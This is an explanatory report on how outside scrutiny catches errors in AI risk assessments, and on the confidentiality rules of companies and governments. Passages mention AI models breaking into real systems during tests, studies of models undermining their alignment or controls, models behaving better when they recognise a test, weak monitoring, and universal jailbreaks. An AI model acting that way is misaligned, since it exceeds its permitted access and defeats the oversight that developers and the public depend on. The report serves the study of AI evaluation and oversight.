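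The summary of OpenAI's study gives the number of participants and the gains in score, which would have been enough to raise doubts about whether the study was large enough. It does not mention the correction, which appears only in the appendix and the footnote. Some readers took the summary to mean more than it did. According to the title of one online post, the report "also finds no effect of current LLMs" on the viability of bioterrorism attacks.

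### The claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues reported in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks, giving the exact figure as 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks (80.83%). Two of the four authors held posts at MIT's Sloan School of Management, and the other two worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

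In October, security specialists harshly criticized the paper. One of them, Kevin Beaumont, called it "absolutely ridiculous", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. MIT removed the paper from its website and announced that a revised version was on the way, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

Siegel and colleagues classed an attack as AI-enabled if they believed the group behind it used AI, whether or not the group had used AI in that attack.

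Their evidence that these groups used AI was also weak. For four of the eight groups they counted, they cited advisories from the US government's cybersecurity agency. Gooding (2025) observes in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* that none of them mentions AI. For a fifth group, Akira, they cited a web page warning that the group was poised to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, but the attacks they counted took place in 2024.

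The total of 2,811 recorded ransomware attacks that Siegel and colleagues gave for 2023 and 2024 is also wrong. Another table in their paper lists yearly attacks by ten groups, and the figures for 2024 alone add up to 2,811.

| Group | Attacks in 2024 | Counted as AI-enabled |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | 815 |
| RansomHub | 548 | 548 |
| Play | 340 | 0 |
| Akira | 314 | 314 |
| Medusa | 199 | 0 |
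| BlackBasta | 189 | 189 |
| ALPHV | 155 | 155 |
| Cactus | 93 | 93 |
| DragonForce | 84 | 84 |
| Funksec | 74 | 74 |
| Total | 2,811 | 2,272 |

The 80% is therefore eight groups' share of the attacks by ten groups, not of all ransomware attacks. The ten-group total also can't cover two years, because the same groups carried out another 2,751 attacks in 2023. The table's heading describes all ten groups as associated with AI, which would have made the share 100%.

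Beaumont also had evidence independent of the paper. According to a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, companies that investigate break-ins keep finding the same old causes, such as stolen passwords and devices that nobody has updated. This makes it very unlikely that AI was behind most attacks. It does not rule out some use of AI, because records of how criminals got in may not reveal who or what wrote their software or ransom notes.

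A specialist could tell from the summary alone that the 80% figure did not fit the experience of people who investigate attacks, but showing where it came from required the tables and footnotes. Publishing these made the correction possible, though they had been public for about six months before the criticism that led to the paper's withdrawal. The withdrawal removed the evidence from its original address, so Gooding had to link to an archived copy.

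### Was Claude Mythos Preview a leap in hacking ability?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and described it as a leap in finding software weaknesses and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic considered the model so dangerous that it first offered it to selected organisations so they could secure their own software. Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines public scores from about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Most of the benchmarks test the second skill. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The two intervals overlap, so the index is much better evidence for a jump than for its exact size.

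Epoch AI had to estimate the highest possible score on the ExploitGym benchmark because details were missing. ExploitGym asks a model to take control of a program by using one of 898 known weaknesses, but some of them do not allow this. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI privately that 60% to 70% probably do. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as a perfect score, so a raw score of 50% counted as 77%. It reports that its results would barely change if it had chosen any other maximum of at least 50%.

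UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack called Cooling Tower on three of ten attempts, while every other model failed on all ten. This was strong evidence of the model's capability, but Epoch AI needed the average number of steps the model completed to include the result in its index. UK AISI had not published that number, so Epoch AI left the result out.

The first skill, finding weaknesses, was harder to assess. Epoch AI counted the serious weaknesses recorded for 21 organisations, including partners in Anthropic's programme, and found 142% more in April than the 2025 baseline and 262% more in May. Mythos Preview may have been better at finding weaknesses, but the increase could also reflect more searching. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and people who search much harder will find more even with an older model. To separate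 the two explanations, someone would have to give Mythos Preview and an older model the same budget on the same software.

Other evidence suggested that the gain in this skill was modest. The security company AISLE reported that some small, openly available models could recognise several of the weaknesses Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, although recognising a weakness may be easier than finding it. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms.

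Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large improvement at exploiting weaknesses, but that its advantage in finding them was unclear and probably came mostly from fewer false alarms and better judgement of which weaknesses mattered. Epoch AI's evidence about false alarms is mixed. The curl maintainers thought there were few, and the four they received were a small number to check, but they had received only five reports in total.

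Some of the sceptics also made a mistake when they argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, because they relied on tests of an early version. Anthropic gave its partners a much stronger version in April, so a test result is of little use to readers who don't know which version was tested. UK AISI found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps when it tested Mythos Preview (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*).

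Nobody could have judged Anthropic's claim about exploitation or its claim about discovery from the announcement alone. Epoch AI could check the exploitation claim without access to the model because other organisations had published scores for many models on the same tests. It could not settle the discovery claim because nobody had published a comparison at equal cost.

### Anthropic's risk report of August 2026

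Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) covers the dangers of misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside commentary, describes the misalignment section as the most formal of the three.

In that section Anthropic gave several reasons for thinking the risk was low. It thought its models were unlikely to be concealing strong abilities. It also thought it very unlikely that severe misalignment its staff had not noticed would affect a model's behaviour in general. If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, Anthropic expected its monitoring and other safeguards to have some chance of stopping it, and a better chance if the misalignment was known or limited to certain situations.

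Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for the evaluator METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They read the internal version of the report on terms that let Anthropic veto their review. They describe their work as fairly light and report that Anthropic removed nothing from it and that their conclusions did not change before publication.

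The outside reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put much less weight on alignment training and safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

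Readers of the public report or the summary could not have found that last problem, even though the report has an appendix on monitoring, with sections on how Anthropic tested it and on its important limitations. A long document can still give too favourable an impression if it leaves out the most telling examples.

Both sides agreed about the risk, but their reasons matter for judging later models. Developers keep making their models more capable, so safety that comes from limited ability is temporary. Anthropic's argument gives reason to expect that alignment and monitoring will keep the next model safe when limited ability no longer does. Anyone who instead accepts the argument of Jurkovic and colleagues has much less reason to expect that, and would want new evidence before trusting a stronger model.

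Their agreement is also fairly weak reassurance, because they were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

For a second review in November, Anthropic this time gave the reviewers extensive unpublished data as well as a private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Such a threshold is meant to give a developer time to prepare before the danger is serious, so a missed warning can be an important error even when the risk is still low.

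Preparing for an outside review also exposed an error in Anthropic's work. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but an error in the set-up connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have had internet access.

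That search had missed some of the relevant transcripts. Anthropic's staff noticed them in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth incident among them, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million of these for closer review by Anthropic's model Claude, which found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

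Anthropic's staff, not METR, found this error, but they did so after METR's review led them to look at the files again. An outsider with only the July announcement could not have prompted that second look. The figure of 141,000 showed roughly how thorough the search was, but not which transcripts were missing from it.

### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

The fullest evidence comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard University's Belfer Center in November 2026. Four researchers at the centre reviewed 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 findings about leading AI models. Of these, 211 were adverse results about a particular model or developer that could count as a safety hazard under the companies' own frameworks.

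The researchers judged that 179 of the findings involved a significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they found no public record of a specific and proportionate response by the company. A response counted only if the company publicly credited the finding and did something like change the model, add a safeguard or limit access. Governments and other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one of those cases led to binding action.

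The 86% is best read as an upper limit on how often companies failed to act, assuming the researchers classified the findings correctly. A company would count as having done nothing if it repaired a weakness quietly or without naming the evaluator. Companies may have good reason to keep some repairs quiet, for example if the details would help attackers. Others may have investigated a finding and decided it was wrong.

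If a company does not say what it did about a finding, the evaluator cannot easily check whether the fix worked, and other developers cannot learn from it. The Belfer Center researchers recommend formal rules for responding to findings and checking fixes, modelled on those in industries such as food, drugs and transport.

Most of the 1,120 findings also differ from the errors described above. An evaluator who shows that a model can help with an attack has found a danger, but the developer may have reported it in its own assessment. The Belfer Center's figures therefore don't show how many company assessments contain mistakes.

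### Errors that leave no public trace

The known errors are not a fair sample of all errors. Suppose developers produce 100 risk assessments, 50 published in full and 50 only as summaries, and ten in each half have a serious flaw. (All these numbers are invented.) At the catch rates used earlier, 60% for a full assessment and 10% for a summary, the public learns of six errors in the first half and one in the second. Anyone who counted only the known errors would wrongly conclude that the developers who published in full did much worse work.

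A developer could reasonably worry about that comparison. OpenAI's trial drew so much statistical criticism partly because OpenAI published the sample sizes, the tests and a footnote that undermined the trial's conclusion. A company that ran the same trial and published nothing would have avoided that criticism.

Agreements between developers and evaluators can also hide errors. Some contain an exit clause that lets a developer keep a review's findings from the public. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that readers may then learn only that a review took place. Even published reviews can have gaps that readers don't know about. A wider METR report on several developers leaves out some supporting context without marking each omission, even though the developers had let METR publish the report without their approval.

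Developers may also correct an assessment before anyone outside sees it, which is good for safety but makes review look less useful than it is. The public can occasionally see part of this process. METR (2026) reviewed two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March 2026, of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. It published both reviews, with an appendix on the differences between them.

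Which errors outsiders find depends on what developers write down. Anyone with the numbers can check a percentage, but many judgements about AI risk are too vague to check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standard claims that others could clearly confirm or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. This may be why many of the known errors concern statistics, counting and missing evidence. A mistaken idea of how AI could cause a catastrophe might be more serious, but the mistake would be much harder to prove.

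No study gives the share of flaws that outside scrutiny catches, but two teams could estimate it by checking the same assessments separately. Suppose the first team finds 12 flaws, the second finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's flaws, which suggests that it catches about half of all flaws and that there are about 20 in total. Together the teams have found 16, so about four remain.

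Two teams that each list the flaws in a risk assessment can use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many flaws both missed. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake. If the teams share assumptions, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. The estimate also leaves out any flaw that neither team could have found because the developer withheld the evidence.

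## What do AI companies keep confidential, and under which rules?

When a developer withholds part of a risk assessment, it usually relies on trade-secret law or on a contract with someone who has seen the material, such as an employee, an evaluator or an ordinary customer. Each of these tends to keep a different part of the method confidential.

| Rule | Who has to obey it | What it tends to hide |
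|---|---|---|
| Trade-secret law | Anyone who got the information in confidence or by theft | Elicitation, training, computing power |
| Employee confidentiality agreement | Current and former staff | Reasoning and internal disagreement |
| Evaluator confidentiality agreement | Outside testers | Unreleased models, comparisons between developers |
| Terms of service | Customers, including most academics | Weaknesses that nobody was free to test for |
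| Right to review a report | Whoever wrote the report | The evidence behind the conclusions |

### Trade secrets

A trade secret is business information that the law protects because it is valuable and secret. In the United States, its value must come from competitors not having it, and the owner must take reasonable steps to keep it from them. The owner can sue people who steal the information or break a promise to keep it secret, but not a competitor who works it out independently or by buying the product and taking it apart.

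Trade secret law protects information only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, which makes companies cautious. A developer that explains its training methods to someone who hasn't agreed to keep them confidential may lose that protection, so reviewers have to sign a confidentiality agreement first. But the law permits secrecy without requiring it, so a developer that cites trade secrets when it leaves something out of an assessment has chosen to leave it out.

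Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information. Outlines of such information are often public. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of an index that grades developers on openness, lists Anthropic's sources of training data: web crawling, its own products, licences, human annotators and data it generates itself. A competitor would learn far more from the proportion of data from each source and how Anthropic filters it.

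Elicitation is the most commercially valuable part of a risk assessment, because a technique that brings out a model's full ability in a test may also improve the product. Suppose the invented developer with the 60 laboratory questions used a new training technique to raise the model's score. Publishing the technique would let competitors copy it, but without it readers cannot judge whether the developer tried hard enough to find the model's limit. The number of questions, the number of attempts and the treatment of crashed runs are almost useless to a competitor, so trade secrecy is a weak reason to leave them out.

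Disclosure and confidentiality conflict most in assessments of automated AI research, where the danger is that AI systems speed up the development of their successors. The best evidence of that danger is how quickly a company's own research is progressing and why, which is also what its competitors would most like to know. An unnamed person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this kind of overlap leads to arguments and redactions (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026).

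### Confidentiality agreements

Employees usually promise not to disclose what they learn at work. The promise covers technical secrets and can also cover the discussion that led to an assessment. If a third of a safety team thought a threshold was too high and was overruled, the published report may give only the threshold, although readers would also need to hear from those who disagreed.

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 allows people to disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of the law. An employee who thinks the company tested its model badly may have no violation to report, since a bad test is not necessarily illegal.

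Evaluators also sign agreements, and they need their own rules to avoid breaking them. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels, ranging from public information to information restricted to a few people. Its staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows whose model it is. They also avoid confirming that they lack access to a model, because a listener who hears enough denials can work out which models they do have access to.

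These rules mostly don't restrict METR's own tasks and procedures, which circulate more widely inside the organisation and much of which it eventually publishes. The rules are much stricter about overall judgements. Staff may point out that a company's safety framework lacks something METR recommends, but outside official statements they should not remark that no company has a model close to doing a certain task, because this could reveal the results of confidential tests. The people best placed to correct a popular mistake about what AI can do may therefore have to leave it uncorrected.

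### Terms of service

Most academics buy access like any other customer, without negotiating with the developer, and accept its terms of service. These commonly forbid customers to bypass a model's safeguards or try to extract how it works. A researcher who wants to measure how easily the safeguards fail has to try to bypass them, and the developer can close the researcher's account for it. A contract can thus forbid reverse engineering that trade-secret law allows.

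In this case, the missing information is the result of a test that researchers were afraid to run or didn't publish, not something left out of the developer's report. Some developers offer a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test in good faith and report what they find. Researchers can also download an openly available model and run it on their own machines, where they have no account to lose, but they can't do this with the leading commercial models, which developers keep on their own servers.

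### The right to review a report

A developer's agreement with an evaluator normally lets the developer read the report before publication. The developer may also be able to comment on the report, remove passages, or delay or block its publication.

A company's comments can improve a report, but redactions remove information that readers might have used. After Anthropic commented on their October review of its risk report, Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes and kept their conclusions. In 2025 Sato, a member of METR's staff, listed what METR had removed from its public evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning, and some background on an interim report it had sent to OpenAI. Sato said that none of this affected METR's conclusions, but without the longer extracts, readers were less able to judge whether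 they would have interpreted the model's reasoning in the same way.

Delaying a report until after the company has released the model can do as much damage as redacting it. A developer may also keep control by summarising the outside evaluators' work itself. In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, OpenAI said that government institutes and three private evaluators had tested early versions of its model o3. It reported their findings in its own model reports "where possible and relevant", which left OpenAI to decide what was relevant. This contrasts with the freedom evaluators have during testing, which OpenAI describes as open-ended, with outside teams applying their own methods.

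### The agreements of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that evaluators work inside AI companies and publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access on 12 September, and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for its assessors. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors.

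Two precautions are reportedly under discussion: having company employees watch evaluators at work, and barring an evaluator who works inside one company from working inside the others. The first could make staff less candid with evaluators. The second would make it harder to compare companies and to find evaluators, since few people can do the work.

Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October. It gave six people from METR access similar to an employee's, and compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six also received company equipment and desks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and weaker rights to publish. The new terms are clearly better than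 those for the October review, which Anthropic could have stopped.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four agreements, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit that investigates how AI systems behave) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models). Each assessor has an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Its protocols also cover disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and cool-off periods.

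Two of the assessors have described their assignments. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project on whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Apollo's staff want to know whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project on how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

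| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo Research | OpenAI with Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope | Within an agreed scope |
| Size | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks on site |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models | Whether models undermine their alignment or controls | Quality of internal alignment tests |
| Company's control over the report | Narrow redactions, no veto | Redactions, requests for delay | Redactions, requests for delay |

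NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many AI safety researchers thought OpenAI's programme fell far short of its promise. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI justified the programme by citing the White House Accord, in which companies promised to work with outside evaluators, and that it did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about what "agreed scope" meant. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had taken the full scope to be "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, Apollo may be unable to say whether the models would act against users or whether the safeguards would catch them, according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited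 Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026).

A narrow scope can hide more than a redaction. An evaluator whose report is redacted knows what readers are missing and may be able to warn them, but if the scope leaves out most of a model's training, no outsider knows what the excluded part contains. Apollo had prepared for this by negotiating "meta-transparency", its term for the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. The right did not get Apollo more access, but it lets Apollo tell readers when an assessment is only partial.

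### What Anthropic's redactions removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a company can withhold even from a report it does not veto. METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI use in research accounted for most of the acceleration.

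METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and its redactions seem broad, since they removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

The agreement gave METR the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings depended on them. METR used this right to publish a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the redactions were difficult to describe without revealing the redacted information.

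Much of the missing evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. The redactions are more harmful for this reason. Readers lose little by taking a competent person's word for a clear result, such as a thermometer reading, but a third opinion would be valuable here, and nobody else has the evidence to form one.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an earlier case in which a public report left out uncertainty stated in the private version. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up of its research from AI, but put it at less than a doubling. In the private version, its central estimate was a factor just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two.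 Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

That is 1.5% below two, a tiny gap for an estimate of this kind. The public sentence fairly stated Anthropic's best guess, but readers could easily have taken it to mean that the company was well short of doubling its speed. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The invented developer made the same mistake when it declared its model below the threshold without giving the range of uncertainty.

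Commercial secrecy is a weak defence of this omission. A competitor cannot train a better model by learning that Anthropic was unsure whether a number was above or below two. It might invest more if it thought Anthropic had doubled its speed, but it could already learn from the public version that the acceleration was significant.

### Rules that evaluators set for themselves

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independent testing. It requires evaluators to publish and follow a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they discover. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, is meant to satisfy this requirement.

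Transluce treats security vulnerabilities differently from behavioural flaws. A security vulnerability is something that almost everyone agrees is bad, attackers could soon use to cause real harm, and the developer can fix. One example is a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards on almost any subject. Transluce generally tells the developer about a vulnerability first. If the system is publicly available, Transluce then waits no more than 60 days before publishing, unless the developer is honestly trying to fix the problem and both sides agree to wait longer.

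Behavioural flaws include flattery, deception and a tendency to behave differently during tests. Many have no known fix, so warning the developer confidentially may achieve nothing while customers keep using the product. Transluce decides case by case whether to notify a developer before publishing. It would normally give the invented developer up to 60 days to fix a universal jailbreak in its model, but it could publish at once if it found that the model behaved better whenever it recognised a test.

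The policy also allows Transluce to withhold instructions that would mainly help attackers, personal information, and some of the attacks it used. Withholding those attacks lets Transluce check later whether a repair works. It may also refuse to give advance notice to developers who retaliate against researchers or offer no safe harbour.

Another exception covers access inside a company, where readers would most want the policy to apply. To get that access, Transluce may have to sign an agreement that overrides the policy, and it then promises only to follow the policy's spirit as far as the agreement allows. An evaluator with inside access therefore sees much more than one relying on public access, but may need permission to publish instead of setting its own timetable. Industry-wide standards would help by preventing companies from shopping around for the evaluator with the weakest terms.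 Some experts told Reuters that without such standards or legislation, the companies could end up dictating how outsiders examine them.

### The dispute over secrecy

Anthropic says it does not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see this information and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions. Financial auditors similarly examine a company's private accounts and publish an opinion that investors can use. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the leading developers' industry body, also supports outside assessments to confirm safety claims and add independence, but recommends them only "where appropriate".

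Anthropic's commercial argument for confidentiality is partly about safety, because publishing research methods that would speed up other developers could worsen the danger METR was investigating. This is a better reason than lost profit, but it is also convenient, since the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead. An outsider can't tell which motive led to a particular redaction.

Others doubt that access achieves much without enforcement powers. Julie Andersen Hill, an expert on banking regulation at the University of Wyoming, rejects the comparison between AI evaluators and bank examiners, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report. The proposed evaluators can only investigate and report, while bank examiners can also order a bank to stop a line of business, restrict its growth or force out its managers. Hill thinks the evaluators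 look much like an internal compliance department if the company chooses them, controls what they see and is free to ignore them.

Hill does not claim that bank supervision works perfectly. Examiners have missed major failures and grown too close to the banks, and constant supervision costs small companies proportionally more than large ones. Giving examiners more power would not end secrecy either, since an examiner who could stop a release could still keep all the evidence confidential. But outsiders would have less need to see the evidence if the examiner could act on it.

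On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's report on AI research at the company. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) called the missing information highly commercially sensitive, broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify.

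In a reply under the same title, Byrne (2026) accepted that Anthropic might have grounds for not publishing the material, but argued that it could still show the report to the committee in confidence. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and said the refusal reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's distinction between publication and confidential disclosure is sound. The risk that competitors will read something is a strong reason not to publish it, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a few legislators. Every extra reader makes a leak more likely, and members of parliament may struggle with evidence that METR's researchers found ambiguous. Those are reasons to limit the number of readers and let the committee bring an expert, but they don't justify restricting the evidence to the company and the evaluator it invited.

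Cotra warns that the field may be unable to develop safety standards if it has to rely on private judgement, a problem that confidential copies would not solve. Companies publish their models' scores on alignment tests, for instance, but it is hard to tell whether training made the models safer or only taught them to do well on the tests. To find out, researchers would need to know how the companies trained the models, which is among the things companies are least willing to share.

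## What do governments keep secret, and on what grounds?

An official who publishes a classified test may go to prison, whereas an evaluator who breaks a confidentiality agreement with an AI company may face a lawsuit and lose access to its models. State secrecy also applies to people who never agreed to it, and the officials who impose it seldom have to justify it to anyone without a security clearance. In 2026 the US government extended state secrecy to much of its own work on AI risk.

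### How secrecy law reaches AI research

An executive order of 2009 sets the general American rules on classification. Officials may classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it and its release could damage national security. They may not classify it to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment, though outsiders can rarely tell when officials break this rule.

A dangerous subject is therefore not enough to make the invented developer's 60 laboratory questions classified. Suppose government testers add 20 questions based on intelligence about where a foreign weapons programme got stuck. They would classify these, since the questions show what the intelligence services know. They would probably also classify the model's score, because it shows whether a chatbot could have helped the programme. The developer might learn only whether its model had passed or failed, so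 its staff could not check the marking.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 goes further by restricting information about how to design and make nuclear weapons and produce the material for them, no matter who works it out. Lawyers call such information "born secret". A university researcher who tested a chatbot on weapon design could create restricted information by getting a correct answer. The researcher would also struggle to mark the test, because the people who know the right answers are not allowed to confirm them. The law has no equivalent for biology or hacking, the subjects of most tests of dangerous abilities.

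The government tried to enforce this rule against the press in 1979, when it persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had no clearance and had relied on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the rule is compatible with freedom of the press.

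The US government can also make private inventions secret under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. If a defence agency thinks that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent office withholds the patent and orders the inventor not to disclose the invention. An order lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it. The Act matters less for risk assessments, since few evaluators patent their tests, but it could affect a company that applied to patent a new way of training models to find software flaws.

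### The classified benchmark

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the hacking abilities of AI models and to set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

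Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly creates no licensing requirement, but companies may still hesitate to refuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, mentions that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

The order gives the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency, an important role but doesn't make clear exactly what it is. One sentence covers both the threshold and the sharing of assessments with developers and researchers, and the next says that the director makes "such a determination". Read literally, this means that the director sets the threshold. A policy memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*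 takes it to mean that the director decides which models cross the threshold. In a letter to the White House, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) took it to mean that the director decides when to share assessments. The agencies' more detailed framework might settle the question, but the government has not published it.

The order gives no reason for classifying the benchmark, but there are good reasons to hide its tasks. Some tasks might use flaws in software that people still run. A developer that saw the tasks could train its model to pass them or, if it wanted to avoid the designation, to fail them. A hostile government could also learn from them which kinds of attack the NSA considers difficult.

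The case for hiding the threshold is weaker. A developer that knew the threshold could keep a model's score just below it, but the review is voluntary, so a developer that wants to avoid it can decline to take part. An attacker would gain even less from knowing the number of tasks, the number of attempts at each and how crashed runs were treated, and readers need these details to interpret a score.

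Government testing was hardly open before the order. The Congressional Research Service notes that earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave government testers access to new models, did not provide for public transparency. In spring 2026, more companies agreed to submit models to a group overseen by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. The group was to look for risks involving hacking, biology and chemical weapons. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, the administration did not disclose the details of these agreements or what it would do if a model did badly.

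### CAISI stops publishing

About a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its reports on leading models. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) attributes this to several people familiar with the matter. The evidence for the instruction therefore comes from unnamed sources, but five months later an Associated Press investigation confirmed that the centre had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

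CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, but even before the halt it had published only some of them.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June to ask that CAISI be allowed to publish again "to the extent possible". Budd supported a role for the NSA and agreed that adversaries might steal or sabotage American technology, but he also gave a national-security reason for publishing. CAISI had reported serious security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and American businesses could use those reports to avoid unsafe products, while a classified warning would not reach most of them.

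Both CAISI evaluations that Budd cited were of Chinese models. Such evaluations are probably the easiest for an American agency to publish, because it can download the models without signing an agreement and has no reason to protect the developer's business. The same argument for publication applies to American models, which far more American businesses use, but CAISI depends on the cooperation of the companies whose models it tests.

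The centre is also small and politically exposed. The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had no permanent leader in November, after one director lasted only days and the next resigned within months. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

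The halt makes the critics' fear harder to test. When a government institute publishes a score and the method behind it, METR or a university can run a similar test and notice a suspicious difference. Nobody can check an unpublished report for officials' changes in this way. The Associated Press compares the centre with the American road-safety agency, which crashes cars into walls and publishes the data. Car makers and their customers can see how the agency reached its results.

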